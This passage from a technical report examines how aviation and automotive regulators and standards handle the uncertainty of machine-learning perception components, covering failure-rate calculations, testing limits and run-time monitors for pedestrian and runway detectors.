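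An unofficial summary of the opening chapters, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), also says that an AI system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could have its assurance level reduced by one, unless its failure would be catastrophic. If this is accurate and EASA keeps it, a learned component could face less demanding process requirements because of its expected benefits. EASA deals with epistemic uncertainty through process evidence, so the reduction would also mean less evidence about that uncertainty. Justifying the reduction would then depend on showing the safety benefit reliably. For this, the summary mentions data from trial operations in which the system runs without controlling anything.

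In September, EASA (2026) set out its current approach for aviation authorities in the Asia-Pacific region. It suggests that the authorities ask applicants what a system should not be used for, whether validation covers abnormal and rare conditions, and how operators will detect changes in the data after approval. These are sensible questions about missing knowledge, but none of them requires the applicant to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

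### A standard that treats a trained network as correct or incorrect

Rules of this kind usually leave the technical detail to an industry standard. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation electronics standards, have been working since 2019 on a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. Pai (2023), in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, explained that the committees writing it want regulators to endorse it as an acceptable means of compliance, the status that DO-178C has for ordinary software. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), which describes a chip design for running neural networks, also describes that recognition as expected. Developers would follow a W-shaped process, with one V for designing and validating the model and another for implementing it and verifying it on the flight hardware.

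The target date for publishing the standard has moved from June 2026 to 31 December 2026. The June date comes from SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), given while the committees were working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. The December date comes from EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which still lists ED-324 as a draft. Supporting reports, including one with worked use cases, should follow by mid-2027.

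According to the presentation, the first issue covers only components at DAL C or below that use supervised learning and finish training before entering service. For aircraft, this matches EASA's limit. Ground-based air traffic systems use two other software assurance scales, and the draft goes one level higher on both than EASA's concept paper does. A developer of such a system might therefore comply fully with the standard and find that EASA does not yet accept the application.

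The committees justify the ceiling as protection against "novelty uncertainties". Their presentation does not mention aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty, and their view of a network's errors differs from EASA's. They treat a deployed model as software, which is either correct and qualified, possibly with a list of known problems, or incorrect and not qualified. In their view, only the supporting hardware, such as sensors and processors, can fail at random.

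This can apply even to a component that everyone expects to make mistakes, because the presentation also equates safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and the acceptance of some errors. Suppose a requirement is that the runway position must be within 3 metres of the truth in at least 99.9% of test images. A network that manages 99.95% counts as correct, although it misses by more than 3 metres in 5 of every 10,000 images. The requirement now sets the tolerated error rate, so someone has to justify the 99.9%.

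The positions of EASA and the committees might be compatible, because a threshold that a network has passed can also be used to calculate a failure probability. But they could lead to different safety assessments. An engineer who treats the network as correct software might leave its remaining errors out of the probability calculation, as with a program developed under DO-178C. EASA's concept paper calls for including those errors where the assessment is quantitative. EASA's approach is safer here, because a requirement that allows errors in 0.1% of images makes it explicit that errors will occur.

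*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) is an early use of the draft and shows how its requirements might look in practice. The paper describes a network that estimates a helicopter's weight in flight. Its developers write requirements as thresholds on performance metrics, together with confidence intervals. A confidence interval expresses epistemic uncertainty about a metric, because the developers measured it on a limited number of flights. It does not measure how uncertain the network is on any one flight. For a DAL C component, a confidence interval is probably more useful to an assessor than an ensemble's uncertainty estimate, because the assessor can check it with a standard statistical method.

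### The United States and the United Kingdom

The FAA has not gone as far as EASA in writing objectives for learned components. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is a plan of work that distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. It favours gaining experience with low-risk uses before moving to more critical ones. It also relies on industry standards, so the delay of ARP6983 matters as much in the United States as in Europe.

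The FAA distinguishes learned components by when they learn, not by the kind of uncertainty involved. If a component stays fixed after training, an assessor can in principle examine the same network that will fly. A component that keeps learning during operation might reduce its own epistemic uncertainty, but each update could also introduce errors that nobody has examined. The first issue of ARP6983 excludes components that keep learning.

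Until general rules exist, authorities can deal with individual products through special conditions, which are additional requirements for a product with a novel feature that existing specifications do not adequately cover. EASA and the FAA both use them, and the UK Civil Aviation Authority has the same power. A special condition for a runway detector could include requirements that no general rule yet contains, such as separate calibration results for night and haze, or a demonstration that an epistemic estimate rises on withheld images of snow. It would bind only the applicant for that product.

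## Can a model's uncertainty be turned into a failure probability per hour?

Numerical safety targets for aircraft functions and car hardware are failure rates per hour, whereas an uncertainty estimate describes one image. To convert the estimate into a rate, an engineer has to work out four quantities in turn, each depending on its own assumption.

| Quantity | How to obtain it | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
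| Chance of an error on one image | Read it from the model's output | The output is calibrated in the conditions of use |
| Average error rate per image | Average over many images | The images have the same mix of conditions as in service |
| Chance of an error per encounter | Combine all the images of one pedestrian or one landing | The engineer knows how errors in successive frames depend on one another |
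| Hazardous events per hour | Multiply by the encounters per hour and by the chance that nothing else prevents harm | Other safeguards do not fail in the same situations |

The first quantity has to be a probability of error, because multiplying 0.86 bits by a number of frames does not give an expected number of errors. The ten networks' average output is 0.5 for both input A and input B, so the car has an even chance of being wrong whether it brakes or drives on. Splitting the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts distinguishes the two inputs but does not change this chance.

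If the detector's probabilities were perfectly calibrated, averaging its chances of error over many unlabelled frames would give the error rate. But the rates that matter are very small, and a calibration error of 0.01 is 100 times as large as an error rate of 10⁻⁴. To check a stated probability of 10⁻⁴, the developer would need labels for several hundred thousand frames, since 100,000 frames would contain only about ten errors. With that many labels, the developer could count the errors and would not need the uncertainty estimate.

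The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* divides the average error rate in a way that resembles the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The Bayes risk is the lowest error rate that any predictor could achieve on the given inputs, and it corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty. The excess risk is the error that a particular network adds, through causes such as too little data or an unsuitable design. A failure rate depends only on the sum of the two, and nobody can calculate either one exactly because the true distribution of images and labels is unknown.

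The measured failure rate also depends on the mix of test images. EASA asks for test data that cover the whole ODD, and *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* proposes requiring at least one test in every relevant combination of conditions, however unlikely. But to estimate the failure rate in service, the developer needs test data in which conditions appear as often as they do in service. Suppose the runway detector fails on 5% of images with snow and 0.1% of the others. If 1% of landings involve snow, the average failure rate in service is 0.15%, but a test set with snow in 10% of its images gives 0.59%. The developer can correct this by weighting the images, but only with a good estimate of how often snow occurs.

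### Errors in successive frames

Suppose the pedestrian detector analyses 10 frames a second and misses a visible pedestrian in one frame in 10,000. During an hour on a busy street with someone always in view, it analyses 36,000 frames and has 3.6 misses on average. Misses that are bunched together are far more dangerous than scattered ones, but the average is the same in both cases.

Cars usually have a tracker, a program that follows each object from frame to frame and bridges short gaps. Suppose it loses a pedestrian only after five missed frames in a row, or half a second. If errors were independent and each frame had a 10⁻⁴ probability of a miss, the probability of five in a row would be (10⁻⁴)⁵, or 10⁻²⁰. The tracker would lose a pedestrian about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ times an hour, far below any target in aviation.

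Successive frames look almost the same, however, so errors tend to persist. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes dependence between software tests with two numbers that also suit video frames. X is the probability that a test fails, and Λ (lambda) is the probability that the next test fails when the last one did. With X at 10⁻⁴ and Λ at 0.9, a run of missed frames lasts ten frames on average. The 3.6 errors an hour are then grouped into 0.36 runs an hour. Of these runs, 66% reach five frames, so the tracker loses a pedestrian 0.24 times an hour, or about once every four hours.

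Both calculations start from the same error rate per frame, but their results differ by almost 15 orders of magnitude. The developer therefore has to measure how long errors last, which requires labelled video rather than a test set of unrelated photographs.

The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty doesn't reliably show how long an error will last. Errors caused by pixel noise should come and go, because the noise changes with every frame, while errors caused by a gap in the training data should last as long as the unfamiliar person is in view. But the figure at dusk may stay ambiguous for several seconds, even though its uncertainty is aleatoric. The networks would also keep missing the costumed pedestrian of input C, even though the epistemic estimate there is zero.

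### From encounters to hours

The White Paper shows how to convert failures per obstacle into failures per hour, using a detector that fails on one obstacle in 1,000. If the car meets an obstacle every minute in a city, the detector fails 0.06 times an hour. If it meets one obstacle an hour in the countryside, the detector fails 0.001 times an hour. The calculation assumes that the detector performs equally well in both places, which is doubtful if most of the training images came from cities.

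Only some failures are hazardous. Suppose that in one failure out of 1,000, the obstacle is in the car's path and neither the radar nor the driver reacts. The city rate then falls to 6 × 10⁻⁵ hazardous events an hour. If an engineer gets that factor of 1,000 by multiplying separate failure rates for the radar and the driver, the engineer is assuming that they fail independently of the camera. That assumption may not hold on a wet night, when the camera and the driver can both see badly.

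### EASA's proposed calculation

Two of EASA's anticipated means of compliance would link test results to the safety assessment. Under MOC-SA-01-7, developers would need performance metrics from which they can conservatively estimate the probability of each failure mode. MOC-SA-01-8 adds an allowance for the generalisation gap.

For the runway detector, the failure mode might be a position that is more than 3 metres wrong. The developer first needs a metric that reflects this hazard. The average error in pixels would be a poor choice, because it can be small even if a few images give wildly wrong positions. The share of images with an error above 3 metres is better. Its value on the development data is the in-sample error, E_in, and its expected value on new data is the out-of-sample error, E_out:

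E_out = E_in + generalisation gap

The developer calculates an upper bound on the gap and tightens the performance requirement by that amount. If the safety assessment allows errors in 0.3% of images and the bound is 0.2 percentage points, the network may make errors in at most 0.1% of the development images. If the bound is too large to be practical, EASA suggests constraining the training to obtain a tighter one, or changing the system around the network.

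The next step is to calculate how post-processing changes the failure probability. Suppose a wrong position is a major failure condition, with a limit of about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, and each flight lasts two hours. The limit allows about 2 × 10⁻⁵ wrong positions per landing. If the network gave a wrong position on 0.3% of landings, the same rate as for single images, the post-processing would have to catch more than 99% of the errors. Software that rejects sudden jumps in position would easily catch isolated errors, but it would miss a steady error, such as when the network follows the edge of a taxiway instead of the runway.

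EASA also wants developers to find the parts of the ODD where errors are unusually high and deal with them, for example by restricting use. This is necessary because the bounds hold only "on average over all inputs".

EASA cautions that probability in machine learning is hard to relate to safety analysis. In support, it cites the White Paper's discussion of uncertainty and risk, which lists three unsolved problems: identifying all the events that could occur, estimating how probable each one is, and estimating the harm it would cause. The White Paper argues that if software standards recognised random errors, a system's specification should state an acceptable error rate for the model, as it does for hardware.

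The White Paper also recommends treating the probabilities in such an analysis as degrees of belief. Frequencies make sense in games of chance, where the possible outcomes are known in advance, but are hard to apply to events that are very rare or have never happened. On this view, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour expresses how confident the engineers are, so an assessor has to examine their reasons as well as their arithmetic.

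### Bounds on the generalisation gap

The oldest general bound on the gap comes from Vapnik and Chervonenkis. Its main term is proportional to √(VC/N), where N is the number of training examples and VC measures the model's complexity. The White Paper calculates that bounding the gap at about 10⁻⁵ for a model with a VC of 100,000 would require around 10¹⁵ examples. A camera taking 10 images a second would need about 3 million years to collect them. The White Paper calls the approach correct in theory but intractable in practice, and adds that researchers have proved tighter bounds for some cases.

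The bound is so demanding because it has to hold for every network that training could have produced. EASA also allows developers to bound the gap by evaluating the finished network, in which case the calculation doesn't depend on the model's complexity. If a network makes no errors on 300,000 independent test images, the developer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 10⁻⁵. The developer must not have used the images to train the network or to choose between versions. The images must also be independent, so 300,000 frames from a few hundred landings would be much weaker evidence.

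EASA commissioned the research project MLEAP partly to find out which bounds are usable. According to the executive summary of its final report, *MLEAP* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024), the researchers first compared a selection of bounds on a simple image-classification task and then applied them to aviation tasks. The project's cases were transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and the collision avoidance system ACAS Xu. The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones.

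This result is discouraging for the runway detector, because developers generally use deep networks for images. The bounds work best for small networks like those of ACAS Xu, which formal verification can already handle.

Galibert and colleagues also warn that some measures based on the size of a network's parameters correlate negatively with generalisation, so a better value can accompany worse performance on new data. All the bounds depend on assumptions about data quality, and the project found no tool that directly measures whether a data set is complete and representative. The researchers recommend supplementing the bounds with statistical tests, simulation and an analysis of the remaining errors. For example, if a model is 95% accurate, an assessor needs to know how the errors in the other 5% of cases are distributed.

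The full report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), recommends calculating bounds before training, to help the developer decide how much data to collect, and again afterwards, to help check the trained model. The first use seems more realistic for deep networks, since an imprecise bound may still show that a data set is far too small.

### Missed signs on a taxiway

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works in the opposite direction, from a system target to requirements for a neural network. The example system warns the crew of a taxiing aircraft about No Entry signs. Pilots also look out for these signs, so a missing warning is only a minor failure condition, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier safety assessment allotted a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to the learned component missing a sign. Pai uses half of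 this, 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, because an average flight encounters two signs.

The assessment uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to combinations of causes. Engineers normally include only hardware failures in the calculation, but Pai adds the network's insufficient performance, because even systematic errors occur with some frequency.

The system must detect a sign from up to 85 metres away. At 30 knots, a pilot who takes 3 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 66 metres to stop. The remaining 19 metres leave about 1.2 seconds for detection, during which the network analyses 12 images. The software confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them, so 7 misses cause a failure. If the network misses each image independently with probability q, the probability of a failure is

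P = Σ C(12, i) qⁱ (1 − q)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i images are missed. P reaches the target of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when q is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, for which P is 5 × 10⁻⁵. Under these assumptions, a network that misses one image in ten is good enough.

Pai then calculates how many images are needed to measure q with sufficient precision. For a tolerance ε and a probability δ of exceeding it, the number is

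N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε at 0.012, half the difference between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ at 0.001, the result is 26,393 independent images, which a developer could collect.

The weak point is the assumption that misses are independent. Pai acknowledges that successive camera images are correlated, but argues that the requirements remain valid because the assumption is used only to define them. Developers must verify the component with realistic, correlated data and check it against both the limit for single images and the target for whole taxi operations.

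This defence works only if developers carry out the test on whole taxi operations. Suppose 1% of signs are so faded that the network never recognises them, and it misses 9% of the images of all other signs. The network then misses 9.9% of images overall, which meets the limit of 0.1. Yet it fails to confirm at least 1% of signs, which is 50 times the target. The limit for single images is useful to the team training the network, but meeting it does not show that the system is safe enough.

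Developers can test whether a system meets the target for whole taxi operations, 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the system confirmed the sign in 15,000 independent approaches without a failure, the developer could be 95% confident that it meets the target. Approaches to signs at a single airport would not count as independent. The example leaves out false alarms and assumes that the camera works properly and that nothing nearby resembles a No Entry sign. Pai plans to address false alarms in later work and says that leaving them out makes the present requirements too optimistic.

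### The limits of testing

A developer could instead estimate the failure rate directly by testing the complete system and counting failures per hour. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). This falls to 5% when λn is about 3, so after n failure-free hours the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about 3/n.

| Target per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year |
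|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | 1 year |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 100 years |
| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 10,000 years |

A single failure in n hours of testing raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n, so showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would require about 4.7 billion hours. Retraining the network creates a different component, so strictly speaking the count of test hours starts again. Simulation can supply many more hours, but the resulting rate applies to the real aircraft only if the simulator reproduces the conditions that cause failures.

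Two papers from 1993 made this case against claims of extreme reliability for ordinary software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that no practical amount of testing could establish the failure rates required of life-critical systems. They also rejected a common workaround, combining several versions of a program and multiplying their failure probabilities. The multiplication assumes that the versions fail independently, and confirming this precisely enough would also take an infeasible amount of testing.

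Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that someone who starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate and then sees t hours without a failure should give the system only an even chance of surviving another t hours. They also considered whether to add other evidence, such as a good development process or experience with similar products, but found it too weak to justify confidence in rates like 10⁻⁹ per hour.

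These arguments do not depend on how a component was made, so they also apply to learned components. However, EASA initially accepts learned components only up to DAL C, and a large test programme could directly check the corresponding rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. EASA gives other reasons for this limit, but the table also supports it.

### Adding prior confidence

Conservative Bayesian inference partly addresses these limits. It combines test results with engineers' existing confidence, but they have to state only a few beliefs, not a complete prior distribution. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) applies it to self-driving cars, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) uses the same theorem.

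Engineers state their confidence θ, before road testing, that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. Many priors are compatible with this statement. The method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim that the rate is below p, so the conclusion holds for all the others. When there have been no failures, the worst prior places probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. Bayes' rule then gives the number of failure-free hours needed for confidence c:

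n = ln[ c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ] / (p − ε)

The two studies count miles, but the calculation is the same for hours. This example sets p to the EU's indicative criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour for fully automated vehicles and treats each fatal accident as one death. It assumes an engineering goal of 10⁻⁸ and a required confidence of 95%. The last column assumes 1,000 cars that each drive eight hours a day.

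| Confidence in the goal before testing | Failure-free hours needed | Duration of the test |
|---|---|---|
| None used (3/n rule) | 30 million | 10 years |
| 50% | 33 million | 11 years |
| 90% | 8.3 million | 2.8 years |
| 94% | 2.1 million | 9 months |
| 95% | 0 | None |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing to a feasible level. The table supports this for cars, but also shows that the amount of testing depends heavily on the prior. Going from 90% to 94% confidence cuts about two years of testing, and few engineers could justify choosing one figure over the other. At 50%, the method requires slightly more testing than the 3/n rule because it uses the worst case for everything the engineers did not specify. For an aircraft target of 10⁻⁹, with a goal of 10⁻¹⁰, 90% confidence would still require 830 million hours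 of testing.

According to *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, the prior confidence could come from simulation or from verifying the car's safety subsystems. This is plausible when a simple, conventional subsystem can stop the car whatever the network does. Prior confidence is much harder to justify for a pedestrian detector on its own. The engineers would need 90% confidence in a failure rate ten times lower than the one they want to show, and Littlewood and Strigini's doubts about other evidence apply to that confidence too. A low estimate of epistemic uncertainty would not justify it, because the estimate can be zero for errors that all the networks share.

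The method also needs a lower limit on the failure rate, set at the best that current technology could achieve. Without one, a single failure in testing would reduce the conservative confidence to zero, because the worst-case prior could then consist only of perfect systems and bad ones, and the failure would rule out the perfect ones. If the limit is 10⁻¹⁰ and the prior confidence is 90%, one failure raises the required testing from 8.3 million hours to about 77 million. With the same failure, the standard calculation without a prior would require 47 million. A manufacturer that expects a failure or two during testing may therefore need more hours with the conservative method than with the standard one.

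Both studies of self-driving cars treat failures in different miles as independent. Salako and Zhao drop this assumption and let assessors state how confident they are that successive tests are positively or negatively dependent. In their model, the probability of n tests without a failure is roughly e^(−nX(1 − Λ)). If Λ is 0.9, the developer needs ten times as many failure-free tests to support the same claim about X as when Λ is 0. Millions of hours from a fleet that drives the same motorway every day would be weak evidence about the car's failure rate on other roads.

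## Can an uncertainty estimate serve as a safety mechanism during operation?

A car or aircraft could stop relying on its network whenever an uncertainty estimate exceeds a threshold, even if nobody can convert that estimate into a failure rate. This requires a run-time monitor, a function that checks a component's inputs or outputs during operation and triggers a safe reaction. The system might reject the output, slow down, hand over to a person or switch to a conventional backup. The estimate has to be high when the network is about to make a dangerous error and low nearly all the rest of the time, but it doesn't have to be an accurate probability.

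### Choosing a reaction

In principle, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty call for different reactions. The car needs better information about the ambiguous figure at dusk (input A), so it can use another sensor, such as a thermal camera, or slow down and keep more distance. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs 30 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 14 metres from 30 km/h. The slower car can therefore wait to decide until the figure is about half as far away and about twice as tall in the image.

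For the crouching person (input B), the networks disagree because of a gap in their training data, and a closer view may not resolve the disagreement. The car could use a backup that does not depend on those data, or treat the situation as outside its ODD and stop or hand over control. It should also record the images so that the developer can retrain the networks.

However, retraining takes days or weeks, and the car has about a second to react. The average output is 0.5 for both inputs, so slowing down is sensible in both cases, and the total uncertainty is enough to trigger it. Separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty becomes useful later, when someone decides what to do with the recording.

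There is a stronger case for using the split during a landing. Haze matters less as the aircraft gets closer to the runway, so the crew might reasonably continue for a few seconds on the satellite position. If the network was never trained on snow-covered runways, getting closer may not help, and the crew should abandon the approach earlier. But a monitor could also distinguish these cases by checking whether the total uncertainty falls during the descent. If a monitor that relied on the split misclassified epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric, the aircraft might continue an approach that it should abandon. Current methods separate the two unreliably, so a cautious designer would use the total to trigger the reaction and the split only to sort the recordings.

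The choice of estimator still matters. For input B, a monitor that checks only one network's confidence could get a firm 0.02 and raise no alarm. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022), a study from Volkswagen and the German research organisation Fraunhofer, advises developers to turn the application's needs into a measurable criterion before they choose a method. One example is a medical system that must not interpret a scan unless it is 99.5% certain, which is a requirement on total uncertainty.

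### Requirements for a safety mechanism

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 measure a safety mechanism by its diagnostic coverage, the share of an element's dangerous failure rate that the mechanism detects or controls. The standard treats 60% as low coverage, 90% as medium and 99% as high. Assessors are used to seeing these figures, but the standard defines coverage for random hardware failures, so they do not formally apply when a network misses a pedestrian and no hardware has failed.

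The mechanism must also detect and react to a fault within what ISO 26262 calls the fault-tolerant time interval, which is how long a fault can be present before it may cause a hazardous event. Suppose a pedestrian becomes visible 30 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. Braking takes 16 metres, which leaves about one second for the detector, the monitor and the brakes to respond. A small ensemble on fast hardware could meet this limit, but handing control to a driver who needs 10 seconds would take too long.

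A third requirement is independence, meaning the mechanism must not fail for the same reason as the function it monitors. Engineers look for common causes of failure, such as a shared power supply, and for faults that spread from one to the other.

ISO 26262 sets no general limit on false alarms. Engineers treat an unnecessary reaction as a possible hazard and rate it like any other, because a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. The acceptable frequency of false alarms therefore depends on the reaction they trigger, and slowing slightly is acceptable far more often than a needless emergency stop.

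Aviation engineers reason in a similar way. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) analyse a camera system that warns pilots of other aircraft. They classify the failure condition as minor if the system stops working and alerts the crew, but as hazardous if it stops working without alerting them while another aircraft is on a collision course. The limits for large aeroplanes allow a minor failure condition to be 10,000 times as probable as a hazardous one.

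The same analysis covers false alarms. If the system keeps running below 300 feet, where it should be silent, it may give spurious alerts during take-off or landing, a failure that Cima and colleagues class as major. A warning also helps less when there is no pilot to receive it. On an autonomous aircraft, losing the function during a collision threat is hazardous even if the system reports the loss, and catastrophic if it does not.

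### Independence and shared errors

An uncertainty estimate from the detector itself fails the independence requirement, because it comes from the same image, parameters and chip as the detection. A dirty lens, a flipped bit or a gap in the training data can affect both the detection and the estimate.

When the members of an ensemble run on separate chips, they still share the bias that comes from having the same design and learning from the same images and labels.

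Shared gaps in training data can greatly reduce a monitor's coverage, the share of the detector's misses that it catches. Suppose the detector misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and a second network with the same miss rate monitors it. If their errors were independent, the monitor would detect 99.9% of the pedestrians the detector missed. If half of those pedestrians belong to groups absent from the shared training images, the monitor will miss them too, and coverage drops to about 50%. Cima and colleagues think different models will probably behave differently on unfamiliar data. That would help, but an assessor should ask for a measurement of how often the two networks fail together.

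A radar with conventional software that looks for any solid object in the car's path would be more independent, because it relies on a different physical principle and uses no training images. It would probably raise more false alarms, since it cannot easily distinguish a person from a rubbish bin.

### Counting misses and false alarms

Suppose a detector misses 100 pedestrians in 100,000 encounters. A monitor catches 90% of the misses and raises a false alarm in 5% of the other 99,900 encounters. A second calculation assumes that the monitor catches 50% of the misses, because many of them are confident errors like input C.

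| | Coverage of 90% | Coverage of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Misses caught | 90 | 50 |
| Misses that remain | 10 | 50 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | 4,995 |
| Share of alarms that are justified | 1.8% | 1.0% |

The better monitor reduces the number of undetected misses by a factor of ten, but more than 98% of its alarms are false. Misses are so rare that false alarms in 5% of the correct cases far outnumber them. In a city with one encounter a minute, the car would react needlessly three times an hour. For half of the alarms to be justified, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.09%.

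Whether such a monitor is worth having depends on how the car reacts to an alarm. In an earlier example, a missed pedestrian had a loss of 100 and needless braking a loss of 1. If every justified alarm prevents the harm, the monitor with 90% coverage avoids a loss of 9,000 and causes a loss of 4,995. With 50% coverage, it avoids 5,000 and causes 4,995, a net benefit of only 5. A gentler reaction would increase the net benefit if it still protected the pedestrian.

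A developer can easily overestimate the coverage by measuring it on a test set in which most errors are ambiguous cases. The monitor would perform well on that test set but still fail to flag the costumed pedestrian, because the ten networks' predictions agree.

The same problem has been measured in robots. *RESCUE* (2026) examines monitors that interrupt a robot when a task seems to be failing. One monitor caught 87.9% of failures. Given how often failures occurred and when the alarms came, it would have saved more effort than it wasted only if its false-alarm rate had been at most 1.01%, but the rate was 7.25%. The threshold had been set to give a 5% rate on other data, so the false-alarm rate also rose when conditions changed. The harm in this study is wasted effort, not injury, so the 1.01% limit does not carry over to cars.

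### Measured detection rates

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor for a detector that uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. The monitor reads statistics from inside the detector over several successive frames and estimates whether the detector has missed a road user in a strip 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. The detector missed at least one object in 918 of the 6,019 test frames.

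When the monitor caught 90% of the frames with errors, it also raised false alarms in 64% of the frames without errors. About one alarm in five was justified. If errors occurred in one in 1,000 encounters, as in the worked example, about one alarm in 700 would be justified. Using several frames instead of one helped only a little. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present their monitor as a lightweight supplementary signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

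The detector's own confidence did worse than chance at identifying frames with errors. When the researchers compared a frame containing an error with a correct one, the error frame had the lower confidence only 44% of the time. They suggest this happened because frames with errors tend to contain more objects, and the confidence measure they tested was the highest score in the frame. On a busy street, the detector is more likely to miss an object, but it is also more likely to detect at least one other with high confidence.

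*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three types of monitor on a runway detector. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude lie within the ODD. The second compares the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges with those of the training images. The third checks whether values inside the network resemble those from correct detections. The detector was wrong on 20% of the 2,212 test images, under a strict criterion for locating the runway.

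Each monitor alone caught between 20% and 23% of the errors. Together they caught 48%, which shows that they respond to different problems, but they also rejected 39% of the images the detector had handled correctly.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct cases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar monitor of Yatbaz and colleagues, lenient threshold | 50% | 24% |
| The same monitor, strict threshold | 90% | 64% |
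| Internal values only, Dario and colleagues | 20% | 8% |
| All three runway monitors, Dario and colleagues | 48% | 39% |

Dario and colleagues then added noise, blur and fog to the images. With mild noise, the monitor of image properties caught every error, but only by rejecting 99.8% of all images. The monitor of internal values performed worst under the heaviest noise, as did the detector, and caught only 6% of the errors. The researchers conclude that the availability of such systems is still too low for safety-critical use.

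A monitor trained on examples of failure can do better. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained one to recognise photographs in which a detector misses a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision network. At a threshold that rejects 5% of the photographs in which the detector missed no one, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the accepted photographs, compared with 64.3% across all photographs.

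Three standard methods for recognising unfamiliar images did barely better than chance on the same photographs, which is understandable because the people the detector missed were often in ordinary scenes. Zimmermann and colleagues also tested their monitor on cartoons, sketches, bad weather and other unusual images. The detector found 34.2% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, against 29.1% without the monitor. In their conclusion, they claim about 85% for unusual images too, which contradicts their results table. The monitor also needs a second large network to run alongside the detector, and they have not yet measured the delay this adds.

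### Out-of-distribution detection in CoDANN II

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. Cima and colleagues regard it as essential. A performance figure from development applies in service only if the inputs come from the distribution that the developer tested, so the monitor has to check that they do.

Cima and colleagues begin with simple quantities. Some describe the flight, such as altitude, speed and time of day. Others describe the image, such as average brightness, contrast and entropy, which here indicates how much texture the image has. They recommend calculating these for parts of the image as well as the whole, because another aircraft may be very small. In one example, a helicopter occupies a single pixel of a 12-megapixel image. They also warn against correcting the image before checking it, because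 software can brighten a dark image until its average is normal but cannot restore the missing detail.

Simple quantities miss many differences in content, so developers can add an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it. Any such method tests only a summary of the image. If the summaries have an unusual distribution, the images do too, but images may be unusual even when their summaries look normal, as with a costumed pedestrian in ordinary daylight. Cima and colleagues therefore want developers to quantify the probability that unfamiliar inputs go undetected. The public version of their report gives no measured value of this probability for their own system.

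This check has to come before any use of the network's own uncertainty estimate. Cima and colleagues argue that the estimate makes sense only for inputs similar to the network's training data, because the network learned to produce it from that data. For those inputs, they ask developers to test the calibration and, if necessary, correct it after training. One method is Platt scaling, which fits a simple correction to the network's scores on validation data.

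Calibration matters especially when a tracking filter uses the uncertainty estimate to combine successive images. The usual analysis of such filters assumes that errors average zero, have a known variance and are uncorrelated over time. Cima and colleagues associate isolated errors with aleatoric uncertainty and runs of errors with epistemic uncertainty, although the figure at dusk is an exception.

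Cima and colleagues doubt that a monitor can substitute for assurance of the network itself. There may be no simple safe state, since a car that stops on a motorway or an aircraft that stops on a runway is in danger. Switching to a backup can introduce new faults. A monitor may also need to be as complex as the network to recognise a dangerous situation, in which case the developer would do better to improve the network. Even a perfect monitor would show only that the system detects its failures, not that failures are rare. Cima and colleagues would therefore assign a high assurance level to the network, the tracker and the out-of-distribution monitor together, and would not accept a separate backup as a reason to lower it.

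The argument about complexity is convincing for pedestrians, because any check for missed pedestrians must also be able to recognise them. It is weaker where a simple independent check exists. Cima and colleagues themselves describe an aircraft that uses a network to follow the centreline while taxiing, and satellite and inertial navigation can show when the aircraft has strayed too far from the line.

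### Uncertainty wrappers

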